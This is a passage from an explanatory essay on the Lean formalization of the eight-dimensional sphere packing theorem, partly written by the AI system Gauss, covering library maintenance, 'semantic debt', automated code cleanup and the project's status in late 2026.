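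In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) draws on a much larger project to describe a further danger. The Moonshine Conjecture connects an enormous symmetry group with a modular function, and its formalization in Lean joined two repositories. Guu argues that someone must judge whether the definitions in such a library express the intended mathematics, and must do so again after each update. This takes a lot of work, so people are tempted to treat passing the kernel's check as enough and build on definitions that nobody has reviewed. The result, which Guu calls "semantic debt", is that a library can go on compiling while its users lose track of which claims they can rely on.

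A wrong definition among Gauss's 161 would not affect the meaning of the E8 theorem, because the theorem's statement uses none of them. It could affect a new theorem whose statement used that definition. `cuspWidth` has the right meaning, but Birkbeck had to read it to find that out.

People and AI systems can improve the code after the proof is finished. Lean makes this safer than editing most software, because if the new version has the same definitions and statement and the kernel accepts it, the theorem is still proved, however much the proof has changed. Before the release, Math, Inc. used Gauss to shorten its own code and improve its style, and called this a "first step". The company expects that as the number of AI-written proofs grows, the ability to fit them into a common library will become a basic requirement.

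AI systems may also make some of the maintainers' standards less important. When Birkbeck reported in Hariharan's thread that Gauss's definitions generally had no supporting lemmas, he joked that an AI system might not object to working from the bare definitions every time. If AI systems also repair the proofs after each update, repeated code is much less of a problem than it would be if people did the repairs. People would still find it hard to learn from such code, though, and learning was one of the project's original purposes.

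The first automatic cleanup removed about a quarter of the lines in the eight-dimensional project, but it also deleted the finite-dimensionality theorem, which Poiroux later restored. The packing proof still worked without that theorem, but Birkbeck hoped to see it in mathlib eventually. Someone has to decide what is worth keeping before a system can shorten the rest, and Lean's feedback does not help with that decision.

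The reply is right that the code can be improved, but it underestimates how much judgement this takes. Hariharan and colleagues, including Poiroux, conclude that the next challenge for such systems is to write "high-quality reusable code", beyond just formalizing a proof. They were describing Gauss as it was in early 2026. Newer systems may be better at choosing general statements, and if so, most of the editing could become automatic.

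### The state of the project in late 2026

Whether the theorem counts as formalized depends on the standard used. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Hales (2026) lists sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions among the formalized theorems. Hales defines a formal proof as one that has been checked down to the foundations and rules of logic, and Gauss's proof has met that standard since January. The maintainers also want a readable proof in their own repository, but they had not announced one by early December.

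The joint article by Hariharan and colleagues shows a similar change of emphasis. It appeared on 28 April 2026 as *A Milestone in Formalization*, and later versions are titled *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*. The abstract still calls the verification a "significant milestone", but the new title makes it clearer that the project is unfinished. The version for the International Congress on Mathematical Software also explains more fully how the blueprint relates to Viazovska's paper. It describes the blueprint's argument as largely faithful to hers, apart from Lee's proof of the inequalities.

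Some of the project's work has reached mathlib. The quasimodular form E₂ was there by the time of the article, the dimension formula for level 1 by June, and the derivative D and the Serre derivative by August. People had developed all of these before Gauss's final run. No result that Gauss was the first to prove for the project is known to have entered mathlib.

There is less evidence about the project's own main version. In May, the newer blueprint still marked Poisson summation in d dimensions as incomplete, three months after the team had agreed on its plan. The last dated report on the main theorem is Dvořák's from February. The team may have replaced the `sorry` since then, but on 8 September Carnegie Mellon University ran the headline "A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains". In the project's README, Birkbeck and colleagues still write that the project "attempts to formalise some notions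 about Sphere Packing", though this wording may be old.

The code in pull request 341 uses Lean 4.28.0. By the end of July, Lean had reached 4.32.2, the version that fixed the serious kernel bug. The longer volunteers take to extract the useful pieces of the code, the more repairs those pieces are likely to need. Hariharan and colleagues call the pull request an "archived artifact", which suggests they mean to preserve it as a record.

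Hariharan (2026) called this stage of the work "canonisation" in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, a talk given on 6 August at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in India. Hariharan described the project under the heading "Canonising a Verification" and called the last part of the talk "Towards Autocanonisation". Canonisation presumably means turning a proof that Lean has accepted into code that others can adopt as standard, and autocanonisation, having AI systems do this.

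Several aims from the joint article remained:

- **The inequalities.** Pull request 331 was to prove them by Lee's method.
- **Paths of integration.** The team wanted to extend Gauss's argument for moving the paths to a broader class of shapes.
- **The route of the proof.** The maintainers were still working out how closely Gauss's code follows the blueprint, and might replace parts of it with new proofs.
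- **Gauss's code.** They were cleaning it to bring it up to mathlib's standards.

The team had also promised a second blog post, about the technical work done by people and by Gauss, and a full paper once the project was finished. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026.
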